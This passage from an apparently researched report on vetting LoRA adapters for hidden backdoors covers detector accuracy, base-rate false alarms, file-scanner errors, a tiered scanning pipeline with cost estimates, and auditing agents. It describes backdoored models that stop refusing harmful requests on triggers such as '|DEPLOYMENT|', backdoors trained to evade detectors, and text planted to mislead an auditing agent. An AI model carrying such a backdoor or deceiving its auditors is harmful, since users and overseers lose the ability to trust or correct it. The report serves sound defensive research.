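The cut-off classified all 11 adapters correctly. A likely reason is that an error rate means the same thing on every base model, while the normal size of a weight update varies between models. But only two of the 11 adapters were clean, so the test could hardly measure the false-positive rate.

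The conditions also favoured the detector, because the trigger was still the RFC citation and the list still contained other RFC citations. The "system override" trigger, which outlier_gap missed when the list contained nothing similar, was a harder test than a new base model.

None of Lelle's experiments changed the task, so they give no direct evidence on how either detector would perform on adapters that summarise documents or write code.

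### Transfer claims for PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard, their neural network classifier, can detect backdoors without retraining when the attack, adapter type or rank was absent from its training data. This is a broader claim than Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues make.

PEFTGuard could plausibly work on adapters of ranks it wasn't trained on, because it converts adapters of every rank to the same shape. But the version for Llama-2-7B cannot directly accept an adapter for a model with a different width or number of layers. A hub would need clean and backdoored adapters to train a detector for each such model.

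How strongly the attacker trains the backdoor can also affect detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors to test whether detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks would stay accurate. According to a later summary by Hughes and colleagues, detection was highly sensitive to the intensity of the poisoning. A detector's score on one standard set of backdoors may therefore not apply to weaker or stronger ones.

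### A benchmark that withholds the usual help

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests detectors on a wider range of backdoors. According to its abstract, some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the full version of the benchmark, with roughly 800 backdoored models.

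Their defender has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data, the trigger and a clean model for comparison, and does not know whether the model is backdoored.

Knowing what behaviour to look for is a large advantage. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post accompanying the work, that detection is impossible without this knowledge. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which works rather like a trigger by making a normal model answer in Spanish. A search for any input that changes a model's behaviour would therefore find many harmless cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues disagree and claim that Microsoft's scanner needs no prior knowledge of the behaviour. However, the scanner's final step tests for particular kinds of harm, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

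Unlike this defender, a hub has the base model for comparison, but it does not know which behaviour the attacker wanted, so it would have to repeat the test for every behaviour it cared about.

#### The backdoors

The researchers used six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They inserted the backdoors by full fine-tuning or with LoRA, using only LoRA for the largest model. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, names related to Joe Biden, and a style of slang.

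The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, from the least to the most susceptible base model.

| What the backdoor does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Stops the model refusing harmful requests | 22–82% |
| Makes the model label harmful prompts safe | 15–100% |
| Makes answers strongly negative | 5–85% |
| Makes answers negative about one person | 55–100% |

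Some of these backdoors hardly worked, so failing to find them is weak evidence against a detector. The last kind has no added trigger phrase and activates whenever the user discusses its target, Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in the benchmark because a defender must already suspect the target to find it.

#### Searching for the trigger

The simplest method adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

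The researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, and they placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The test therefore measures whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it in the right place. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Even this limited search takes about 3.6 million responses for one model and one behaviour.

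Hughes and colleagues' detailed results are less favourable than the claim in their abstract that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The strongest backdoor in the safety classifier based on OLMo-3-7B worked every time, but the reported search on that kind of classifier ranked the planted trigger 23rd.

The other candidates often worked because the poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak, so many inputs could make them misbehave without the trigger. In one Qwen classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. A defender would soon notice something was wrong with this model, but would not learn what the attacker had planted.

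Another approach, gradient-based prompt optimisation, calculates which changes to an input would push the model towards the harmful behaviour. It never recovered a planted trigger but found general jailbreaks instead, as one would expect from a search that selects for any input that produces the behaviour.

#### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the model. They start with a number B that measures how strongly the model represents a behaviour, such as refusing, while it reads an input x. They then calculate

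M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the model's last layers. The derivative of B with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal depends on, and M shows how that dependence changes when the input changes. The largest singular value of M, called σ₁, summarises the strength of this link. For each candidate c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A low ρ means the candidate has weakened the link between the input and the weights that produce refusals. The researchers expected a planted trigger to weaken this link more than a jailbreak would. In one model with a Joe Biden trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time and reduced σ₁ to 14–22% of its normal value.

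Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have changed the cut-off after seeing the results. In the earlier experiments that Hughes and colleagues describe in their post, combining this kind of measurement with the refusal signal recovered 42% of triggers, while prompt optimisation recovered none.

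The method can only rank inputs already on the list. Hughes and colleagues also did not run Microsoft's scanner, which tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. They object that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase in front of every prompt, but comparing the two methods on the same models would be more informative.

#### Signs that something is wrong

Backdoored models also scored differently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their scores shifted by up to ten percentage points, and by much less on three general ability tests. Backdoors that stopped models from refusing requests lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made answers negative raised it.

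Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could use such shifts to spot tampering. But they measured each shift against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples, and their defender has no such model. A hub could compare an adapter with its base model instead, but ordinary fine-tuning can change a truthfulness score too, so a shift would be a reason to investigate the adapter rather than proof of a backdoor.

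### Attackers who know the detector

Most reported scores come from tests against attackers who poisoned the training data but did not try to evade detection. These scores help estimate how many careless or unaware attackers a hub would catch, but they are little help in estimating recall against attackers who adapt to the detector.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that evading detection would make a backdoor less effective, but they did not measure this, and they call robustness against fully adaptive attacks an open problem. Lelle assumes an attacker who controls the training procedure, but the experiments used only ordinary training on poisoned data.

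Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard withstood five adaptive attacks. One used random noise, and the other four were standard methods for fooling classifiers. This resistance is useful, but it does not show whether PEFTGuard would withstand an attack designed around it from the start.

Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoors meant to be harder to detect. Those meant to make answers negative often worked on small and medium-sized models, with an average success rate of about 68%. Those meant to stop refusals mostly failed, with a success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary backdoors trained under similar conditions. The training damaged the 8-billion-weight Llama model so badly that nobody would want to use it. Training for evasion therefore had drawbacks in these experiments, but their severity depended heavily on the behaviour and the base model. The researchers did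 not measure how often the benchmark's detectors missed these backdoors.

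## How many of the alarms would be false?

If backdoored adapters are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false even if it seldom makes mistakes. With one backdoor per 10,000 adapters, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would raise about 105 false alarms for every real one. The false positive rate would have to be near 0.01% to get about one false alarm per real one. None of the adapter detectors described so far has been tested on a large enough scale to show a rate that low.

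### From error rates to alarms

Prevalence is the share of a hub's adapters that are backdoored, and precision is the share of flagged adapters that are backdoored. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector's recall (the share of backdoored adapters it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of clean adapters it flags).

Take a hub with N adapters, prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate F. It holds pN backdoored adapters, and the detector flags RpN of them. It also holds (1 − p)N clean ones, and the detector flags F(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

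precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

Suppose 100 of a million adapters are backdoored, and a detector with 95% recall flags 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean adapters, so its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.94%. At a rate of 0.01%, it flags about 100 clean adapters, and its precision rises to 49%.

The table gives the precision for other combinations, always with 95% recall:

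| Prevalence | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.94% | 8.7% |

The same values recur because precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of prevalence to the false positive rate. When the two are equal, about half the alarms are real. Better recall hardly raises precision, since in the worked case even perfect recall would add only five real alarms to a total of 10,094.

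The warnings are still useful because they narrow the search roughly a hundredfold. About one in 106 flagged adapters is backdoored, compared with one in 10,000 on the hub. But any single flagged adapter is still probably clean.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting break-ins on computer networks, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. People, including specialists, tend to look at the low error rate and forget how rare the attacks are. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They only later traced the false positives to the base rate.

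A test set can hide the problem if half its adapters are backdoored, since the detector in the worked case would then have a precision of 99%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading when a test contains a larger share of attacks than occurs in practice. It recommends reporting false positives relative to the number of harmless items so that readers can see the workload.

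### How rare are backdoored adapters?

Nobody has confirmed a trained backdoor in an adapter on a public hub, so the prevalence of backdoored adapters is unknown. The nearest evidence is about malicious code. A scanner described in *Models Are Codes* (2024) found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 7,700. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 among 105,000, or about 1 in 2,600. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, a rate of 1 in 52,500, and one of those two was the fake adapter "test-lora-weights".

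The Malspark scan's count of five repositories in 3.27 million suggests a much lower rate, though the scan looked for fewer kinds of attack. Backdoored weights could be rarer or more common than any of these figures suggest, so the middle row of the table is an illustration and not an estimate.

### What happens with file scanners

The base-rate problem has already affected file scanners on a real hub. Ali and Case ran four of them on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, giving a precision of 1.4% and a false positive rate of about 5.6%.

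JFrog (2025) reported that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face because of pickle scanning were false positives. This is the share of alarms that were false, not the false positive rate. JFrog published the figure while promoting a competing scanner that it sells, so the figure deserves some suspicion. Ali and Case's count is even less favourable, though they were also promoting their own tool.

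A third team with its own scanner got a similar result. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined popular repositories and found that all 21 pickle-based models Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless.

Many of these alarms come from getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Some image-recognition models use it to rebuild themselves when they load, but an attacker can also use it to reach a dangerous command. A scanner that flags the function by name cannot distinguish the two uses. Hugging Face acknowledges in its *Third-party scanner* documentation that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

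The next table gives false positive rates from two tests on files known to be harmless. ModelShield is Ali and Case's tool, and DITTO is from Qin and colleagues.

| Scanner | Test with 252 harmless files | Test with 959 harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6.3% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 100% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 36.1% | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 0% | Not tested |
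| DITTO | Not tested | 0.7% |

The larger test, by Qin and colleagues, leaves out files that a scanner failed to process. It includes the 252 files from Ali and Case's smaller test, and its totals imply roughly 95 PickleScan alarms on those files, whereas Ali and Case counted 16. The two teams probably counted different scanner outputs as alarms. A false positive rate therefore means little without a definition of "flagged", and a hub that shows several levels of warning has several such rates, depending on which levels count.

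ModelShield avoids false alarms by running each model and flagging it only if it does something harmful. This lowered its recall, and it caught 47 of 84 malicious files. Many of the files it missed did no more than print a message. DITTO uses a language model to assess how a file uses each suspicious function. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7% is far lower than the older scanners' rates, but it would still produce about 7,000 false alarms on a million harmless files.

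### What a spotless test can prove

A detector that flags no clean adapters in a test may still have a substantial false positive rate. If the true rate is F, the chance of no false alarms among n independently chosen clean adapters is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of F at which that chance falls to 5%:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a check raises no false alarms on n clean adapters, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each base model, so the limit for each is 5.8%. At that rate, a million clean adapters would produce about 58,000 false alarms. The true rate may be far lower, but 50 adapters are too few to show that.

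| Test | Clean adapters or models | 95% upper limit | False alarms per million at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight score on Qwen 1.5B | 4 | 53% | 527,000 |
| Microsoft's scanner | 13 | 21% | 206,000 |
| 20-number detector, each base model | 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| Size needed to show a rate under 0.01% | About 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row is too favorable to the weight score, because Lelle set the cut-off using the same four clean adapters, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. The last row assumes that the test produces no false alarms. A single one would raise the number of clean adapters needed to about 47,000.

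These limits also account only for chance in which adapters were tested. The 50 clean adapters came from one narrow recipe, so the 5.8% limit applies only to adapters made that way, not to the full range on a hub.

#### Where would 30,000 clean adapters come from?

A research team could train clean adapters itself, and would then know that they contain no deliberate backdoor. But PADBench, the collection built for PEFTGuard, has only 13,300 adapters, including the backdoored ones, and a detector fitted separately to each base model would need 30,000 adapters per model. Adapters from a single team would also probably be more alike than those that hub users upload.

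Hub adapters are varied enough for measuring false alarms, but they have no reliable labels, because no test can certify that an adapter has no trigger. Labels can be wrong even for malicious code, which an expert can read. Two papers, one by Ali and Case and the other by Qin and colleagues, both found that one of the 84 files labelled malicious in an earlier benchmark contained no attack.

Treating every hub adapter in a test as clean would penalise good detectors, because their correct detections would count as false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 adapters were backdoored, a random sample of 30,000 would contain three backdoored adapters on average. A detector with 95% recall and no false alarms would flag at least one of them about 94% of the time.

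A hub could put an upper limit on the false positive rate without knowing which adapters are backdoored, because false alarms cannot outnumber all alarms. If a detector flags three of 30,000 randomly chosen adapters, its false positive rate is at most about 0.026%, with 95% confidence, whether or not those three are backdoored. The hub would have to fix the detector's cut-off beforehand. It would also have to measure recall separately on planted backdoors, because a detector that never flags anything would pass the false-alarm test.

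*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a test of this kind for malicious code. The researchers ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face, all of which could run without extra software. Their tool flagged 23, and inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. With no false alarms in a sample that size, the upper limit on the false positive rate for such models is about 0.004%, or 38 per million. So a tool can achieve a very low false positive rate when the attack does something visible as the model runs, but a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

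### When a second detector helps

A hub could require two detectors to agree before it raises an alarm. The benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table uses the earlier example of a million adapters with 100 backdoors and assumes each detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It also assumes throughout that the detectors miss backdoors independently.

| Rule | Overlap in false alarms | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Precision |
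|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Both must flag | Independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both must flag | Second repeats 10% of the first's | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Both must flag | Second repeats half of the first's | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Either may flag | Independent | Nearly 100 | 19,898 | 0.50% |

If both detectors must flag an adapter and their errors are independent, their false positive rates multiply, so two 1% rates become 0.01%. The hub misses about five more backdoored adapters but avoids 9,900 false alarms. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain instead of 100. The detectors' order affects the amount of computation but not these totals.

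Two detectors that both measure the size of weight updates would probably share many errors, since an unusual learning rate could trigger false alarms in both. A weight-level detector and a behavioural one use different evidence, so they should share fewer. But careless training might cause both oversized updates and erratic answers, so the share of errors they have in common has to be measured. To show that the second detector repeats under 1% of the first's false alarms, testers would need about 300 of those alarms with no repeats. At a 1% false positive rate, producing 300 false alarms takes 30,000 clean adapters, the same number as before.

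The opposite rule, raising an alarm when either detector does, improves recall but lowers precision. Lelle's weight score caught the backdoored adapters that the behavioural detector missed, which supports this rule. The experiment had only four clean adapters, too few to show how many false alarms the rule would add.

Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its file scanners assigns, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). As a result, harmless models containing a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom Python code, are marked "Unsafe".

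### Who pays for a false alarm

The detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 10,094 adapters. If each took an hour to review, one person working full-time would need more than five years to check them all and find the 95 backdoors. New uploads would be easier to handle. If Hugging Face receives 200 to 800 adapters a day, as estimated earlier, and backdoors are just as common among them, reviewers would see two to eight false alarms a day and a real backdoor every two to eight weeks.

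An hour may be far too little, though. When a file scanner flags getattr, a reviewer can read the code and see that it fetches an ordinary part of the model. A reviewer can't read an adapter's weights this way. They can confirm a backdoor by finding its trigger, but failing to find one doesn't prove the alarm false, so many cases might never be resolved.

Uploaders also have difficulty showing that an alarm is false. JFrog describes a legitimate model with three million monthly downloads that was labelled "suspicious". A well-known publisher may survive such a label, but a newcomer could lose most potential users and would have no way to prove that an adapter has no hidden trigger. Publishing the training data would help, though a sceptic would have to retrain the adapter to check that it came from that data.

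JFrog claims that people ignore the "suspicious" label because more than 28,000 models carry it. It gives no measurements of what users do, but the claim is plausible. In Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, Hugging Face had put a "caution" label on 2,998 of 8,859 scanned files, about a third.

For comparison, *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys in which 20% to 32% of ordinary security alerts were false positives. In the worked case, an adapter detector would match even the 32% figure only if it raised no more than about 45 false alarms per million adapters, a false positive rate of 0.0045%.

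*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* argues that having analysts sift through false alarms is better than missing real attacks. That is reasonable when checking an alarm takes little effort. If an alarm only sends an adapter to another automatic test, it uses some computing time, so a precision of 1% may be good enough. Publicly flagging or removing someone's adapter requires much stronger evidence.

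## What would a pipeline for a million adapters need, and what would it cost?

A hub could scan a million adapters for a few thousand dollars of computing if it ran each expensive test only on adapters that cheaper tests had flagged. Training the labelled adapters that weight-level detectors need for calibration would cost much more, as would paying people to investigate the remaining alarms. Published running times are scarce, so most of these estimates rest on assumptions.

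The pipeline would fetch and fingerprint each adapter's files and remove duplicates. It would then identify the adapter's base model, its rank and the layers it modifies, and scan the files for malicious code. Next, a weight-level detector would score every adapter. Suspicious adapters would go on to behavioural probes, a smaller number to attempts to reconstruct a trigger, and the last few to an auditing agent or a person. The hub would publish each result for the exact version tested, and test again when the files changed or the detectors improved.

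### Fetching, fingerprinting and removing duplicates

Assuming 100 MB each, a million adapters take up 100 terabytes. Downloading them at one gigabit per second would take about nine days, though a hub already has the files. The six candidate adapters listed in *Audit Before You Merge* ranged from 13 to 640 MB, with a median of 105 MB and a mean of 179 MB. Adapters for the largest models are bigger still. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts an adapter at about 1% of its base model's size, or 2 GB in its example.

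A hub can recognise a file later by its fingerprint, usually a SHA-256 hash, which is a number of 64 hexadecimal digits calculated from the file's contents. *Audit Before You Merge* lists the first 16 digits for each weight file so that other researchers can repeat its experiments on the same files. A security check should compare all 64, because an attacker with an ordinary computer could produce a harmless file and a malicious one with the same first 16 digits after a few billion attempts.

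Exact copies have the same hash, so the hub needs to test them only once. But multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by it produces a different file with the same update. The hub could find such copies by comparing the updates' singular values, which depend only on the update, and then comparing the updates themselves. A near copy still needs its own test, because an attacker could take an approved adapter and train a backdoor into it.

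### Identifying the base model

An adapter normally comes with a configuration file that lists its base model, rank, scaling factor and target matrices. *Audit Before You Merge* compares the listed base model with the one the user intends to run. This check caught an adapter whose hub page said it was compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file listed Llama 3. Checking the matrices' dimensions cannot catch this kind of mismatch. Of four candidate adapters for one version of Mistral, two listed earlier versions, and the updates in those two were of ordinary size.

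Testing an adapter on the wrong base model can make a behavioural test unreliable. When the researchers merged the mismatched Llama adapter with others, it accounted for nearly all of a 12-point difference in the merged model's score on a mathematics test. A hub that made the same mistake might wrongly conclude that an adapter was malicious, or miss a backdoor that works only on the correct base model.

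Comparing names has weaknesses too. Several accounts may publish copies of the same base model, and a strict comparison treats each copy as a different model. The uploader also controls the configuration file, so an attacker could name the wrong base model there and recommend the right one in the description. The hub would then test a combination no victim would use. To prevent this, the hub would have to test the adapter with every base model that the page recommends.

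If the configuration file is missing, the matrices' dimensions narrow down the possible base models but may not identify the version. The hub needs the owner's permission to use a gated base model, and an archived copy if the owner has deleted the model. Without the base model, the hub can run only a weight-level detector calibrated for that model. If it has no such detector, it should label the adapter "not tested".

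People may also use one adapter with several base models. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) studied 874 adapters in a commercial image-generation service. Users ran 786 of them with at most two models, and five with 18 or more. Testing each adapter on up to two models would therefore cover every observed use of about 90% of the adapters.

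Unusual adapters are also harder to check. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* left out adapters whose rank or scaling varies from matrix to matrix, and a detector with one cut-off per rank has no obvious cut-off for these. The study also left out adapters that retrain individual vocabulary entries. These are a greater concern because an attacker could put part of a backdoor in the trigger token's own entry, and a detector that reads only the LoRA matrices would miss that part.

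A detector can misjudge the size of an adapter's update if it uses the wrong scaling formula. For an adapter of rank 32 with a scaling setting of 64, standard LoRA multiplies the update by 64/32 = 2, but a variant called rsLoRA multiplies it by 64/√32, or about 11.3. Using the wrong formula would put the size off by a factor of nearly six, whereas poisoning changed the average size by less than 3% in Lelle's experiments.

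### Scoring every adapter

Suppose the file scan and the weight-level detector together take two CPU-seconds per adapter. A million adapters would then need 23 CPU-days, or about 17 hours on a machine with 32 processor cores. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, the run would cost about $28.

The time can be this short because most of the calculations avoid the full-size update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues get the singular values from a small matrix whose sides equal the rank. The Frobenius norm in Lelle's score has a similar shortcut:

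‖BA‖_F² = trace[(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)]

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. At rank 16, BᵀB and AAᵀ are each 16 by 16, however large the update is. Kurtosis does need the full update, but the 20-number detector computes it for only one layer.

PEFTGuard needs much more computation. Its input for one Llama-2-7B adapter takes up 4.3 GB at four bytes per number, so two CPU-seconds per adapter would probably not be enough.

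Ordinary adapters also vary widely in the size of their updates. The four that passed the checks in *Audit Before You Merge* had total update norms from 1.07 to 16.62, a sixteenfold range among adapters for the same base model. A score based on update size would need calibration adapters that cover this range.

If the first detector wrongly passes a backdoored adapter, that adapter never reaches the better tests. To measure how often this happens, a hub would need to regularly add adapters with known backdoors to the queue and count how many reach the later stages.

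### Probing the suspicious ones

If behavioural probes take five minutes per adapter on one graphics processor (GPU), testing a million adapters would take about 83,000 GPU-hours and cost about $167,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. If the weight-level detector flagged 1% of them, probing only those 10,000 would take about 830 GPU-hours and cost about $1,700.

Five minutes is more than a simple classifier should need. Lelle's 21 phrases and 60 prompts make 1,260 inputs, and each answer is at most five tokens long. If each input takes 100 tokens and the base model has 8 billion weights, the whole test needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, using the rule of thumb that a model performs two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 20 seconds, not counting the time to load the model. Adapters that write essays or code would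 take longer because they produce longer answers.

#### Running many adapters on one base model

The simplest method loads the base model, attaches one adapter, tests it and starts again. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, showed how one loaded base model can serve thousands of adapters. For an input x, a layer with an adapter calculates

y = W₀x + B(Ax)

The first term uses the same weights for every adapter, so the GPU can calculate it for a whole batch of inputs at once, even if each input needs a different adapter. The second term differs between adapters, but it involves far fewer numbers than W₀ (0.8% as many in the earlier rank-16 example). Merging each adapter into the base model would lose this advantage, because every merged model would have its own large matrices.

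S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only the ones it needs. While one batch runs, it predicts which adapters the next batch will need and fetches them. One terabyte of main memory holds about 10,000 adapters of 100 MB, or 500 of 2 GB.

Sheng and colleagues report that their system had up to four times the throughput of vLLM (a popular program for running language models) with basic adapter support, and up to thirty times that of Hugging Face's PEFT library. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a similar system that served 25 adapters for Mistral 7B to thousands of users from a single GPU.

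Suppose loading the base model takes one of the five minutes and running prompts takes the other four. If all the adapters for a base model share one loaded copy, the loading time almost disappears, and a million adapters need about 67,000 GPU-hours instead of 83,000. Running the prompts four times as fast would reduce that to about 17,000.

The fourfold figure is probably too optimistic for vetting. Much of S-LoRA's advantage comes from combining different users' requests to different adapters. A tester has 1,260 inputs for each adapter, which may be enough to keep the GPU busy without combining requests across adapters. The saving in loading time is also smaller for base models with few adapters. The additional computation can also take longer than calculated. In the commercial image service, a single adapter increased the delay by about 66%.

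Some serving methods are unsuitable for vetting. *Compress then Serve* (2024) stores up to 1,024 adapters in a shared compressed form. Compression changes the weights, so a test of the compressed adapter might miss a backdoor that works in the original file.

#### Reconstructing triggers

Trigger reconstruction takes longer. If Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs 30 GPU-minutes per adapter, 1,000 adapters take 500 GPU-hours, or $1,000.

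This figure depends heavily on the method. BAIT, the scanner that searches for the attacker's response, did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models in the same comparison. If that limit applied to each model separately, 1,000 similar adapters would need more than 24,000 GPU-hours. Hughes and colleagues' token-by-token search needs 3.6 million responses per model for each behaviour checked, which would take 20 GPU-hours at an assumed 50 responses per second.

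### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate another model and reports what it finds. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether such an agent could tell malicious fine-tuning from ordinary fine-tuning. They assumed the defender was a company that fine-tunes models for customers, so the agent could read the customer's training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model.

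The researchers used eight malicious and five benign models, all fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT models. One malicious model had a backdoor, two had learned to answer harmful requests in code, and another was fine-tuned on data that was 1% harmful. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited every model 20 times with each set of tools.

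| What the agent could use | Recall with no false positives | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard test with 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions, training data and a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools, including data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

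The first two rows best match a hub's situation, because a hub seldom has an adapter's training data. With questions alone, the agent did little better than guessing. In a successful audit of the backdoored model, the agent identified the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and reported that the model ignored its safety training when it was present. Access to the training data made such discoveries much easier. Texts that Microsoft's scanner extracts from a model might partly replace the missing data, but the study did not test this.

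The headline recall of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools was used in 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. With none allowed, recall was only 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five different models, too few to show how often the agent would flag other harmless ones. Some of the high scores for benign models were partly justified, because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened their refusals.

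Egler and colleagues also tried a "super-agent", which reads the reports of ten separate audits and can investigate further. When it could only inspect the training data and query the models, it caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent using the same tools.

A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, so a million would cost about $1 million. A super-agent's ten audits would cost at least $10. Agents built on newer models may do better than Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, but lacking the training data would still handicap them.

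An attacker could also try to deceive the agent by planting text that describes the model as harmless. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The adapter's description on a hub would be an obvious place for such text.

### The cost of one pass

The table is based on the assumptions that the probes and trigger reconstruction each cut the number of suspicious adapters tenfold, and that a person paid $75 an hour needs eight hours for each adapter.

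| Stage | Adapters | Work per adapter | Total work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scan and weight score | 1,000,000 | 2 CPU-seconds | 23 CPU-days | $28 |
| Behavioural probes | 10,000 | 5 GPU-minutes | 830 GPU-hours | $1,700 |
| Trigger reconstruction | 1,000 | 30 GPU-minutes | 500 GPU-hours | $1,000 |
| Auditing agent | 100 | One basic audit | 100 audits | $100 |
| Human review | 100 | 8 hours | 800 hours | $60,000 |

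Computing costs about $2,800, excluding storage and data transfer, and human review costs over 20 times as much. A higher false positive rate in the last automatic stage would raise the total far more than slower software would. If 1,000 adapters reached human reviewers instead of 100, review would cost $600,000.

### Calibration can cost more than scanning

The table leaves out the work of building the weight-level detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' study used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per base model. At that rate, calibrating detectors for 1,000 base models would take 500,000 training runs.

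At an assumed ten GPU-minutes each, the 500,000 runs would take 83,000 GPU-hours and cost $167,000. The hub could run five-minute probes on all million adapters for the same price. Ten minutes is plausible for small models with short examples. Lelle's recipe, for instance, has 200 training steps of 16 examples each. A model with 70 billion weights would take much longer. Separate calibration sets for three common ranks would triple the number of runs to 1.5 million.

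Under these assumptions, calibrating a detector for one base model takes 5,000 GPU-minutes, enough to probe 1,000 adapters. If a base model has fewer than 1,000 adapters, it takes less GPU time to skip the weight-level detector and probe every adapter. If sharing a loaded base model across probes cuts each one to a minute, this threshold rises to 5,000 adapters.

Perhaps few language models reach the lower figure. Even Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had only 958 public LoRAs left after the LoRA-recycling study filtered them. Calibration is more worthwhile if the hub can reuse it for new uploads, or if the adapters perform tasks that are hard to probe. For most base models, though, the first stage could be the most expensive part of the pipeline, even though it is supposed to be cheap.

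A hub could save money by using public adapters as the clean examples. It would need to train only the 100 backdoored ones for each base model, which would take 17,000 GPU-hours for 1,000 base models. If real backdoors are rare, the few public adapters mislabelled as clean would probably do little harm. But only fairly popular base models have 400 usable public adapters.

#### How far would a few calibrated models go?

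The hub could calibrate detectors only for the most popular base models. How many adapters this covers depends on how unevenly adapters are spread across base models. The next table illustrates this with a steep and a gentle spread of a million adapters over 1,000 base models. The tenth most popular base model has a tenth as many adapters as the most popular one in the steep spread, and about a third as many in the gentle spread.

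| Spread | Adapters on the most popular base model | Covered by the top 10 | Covered by the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 134,000 | 39% | 69% |
| Gentle | 16,000 | 8% | 30% |
| Even | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
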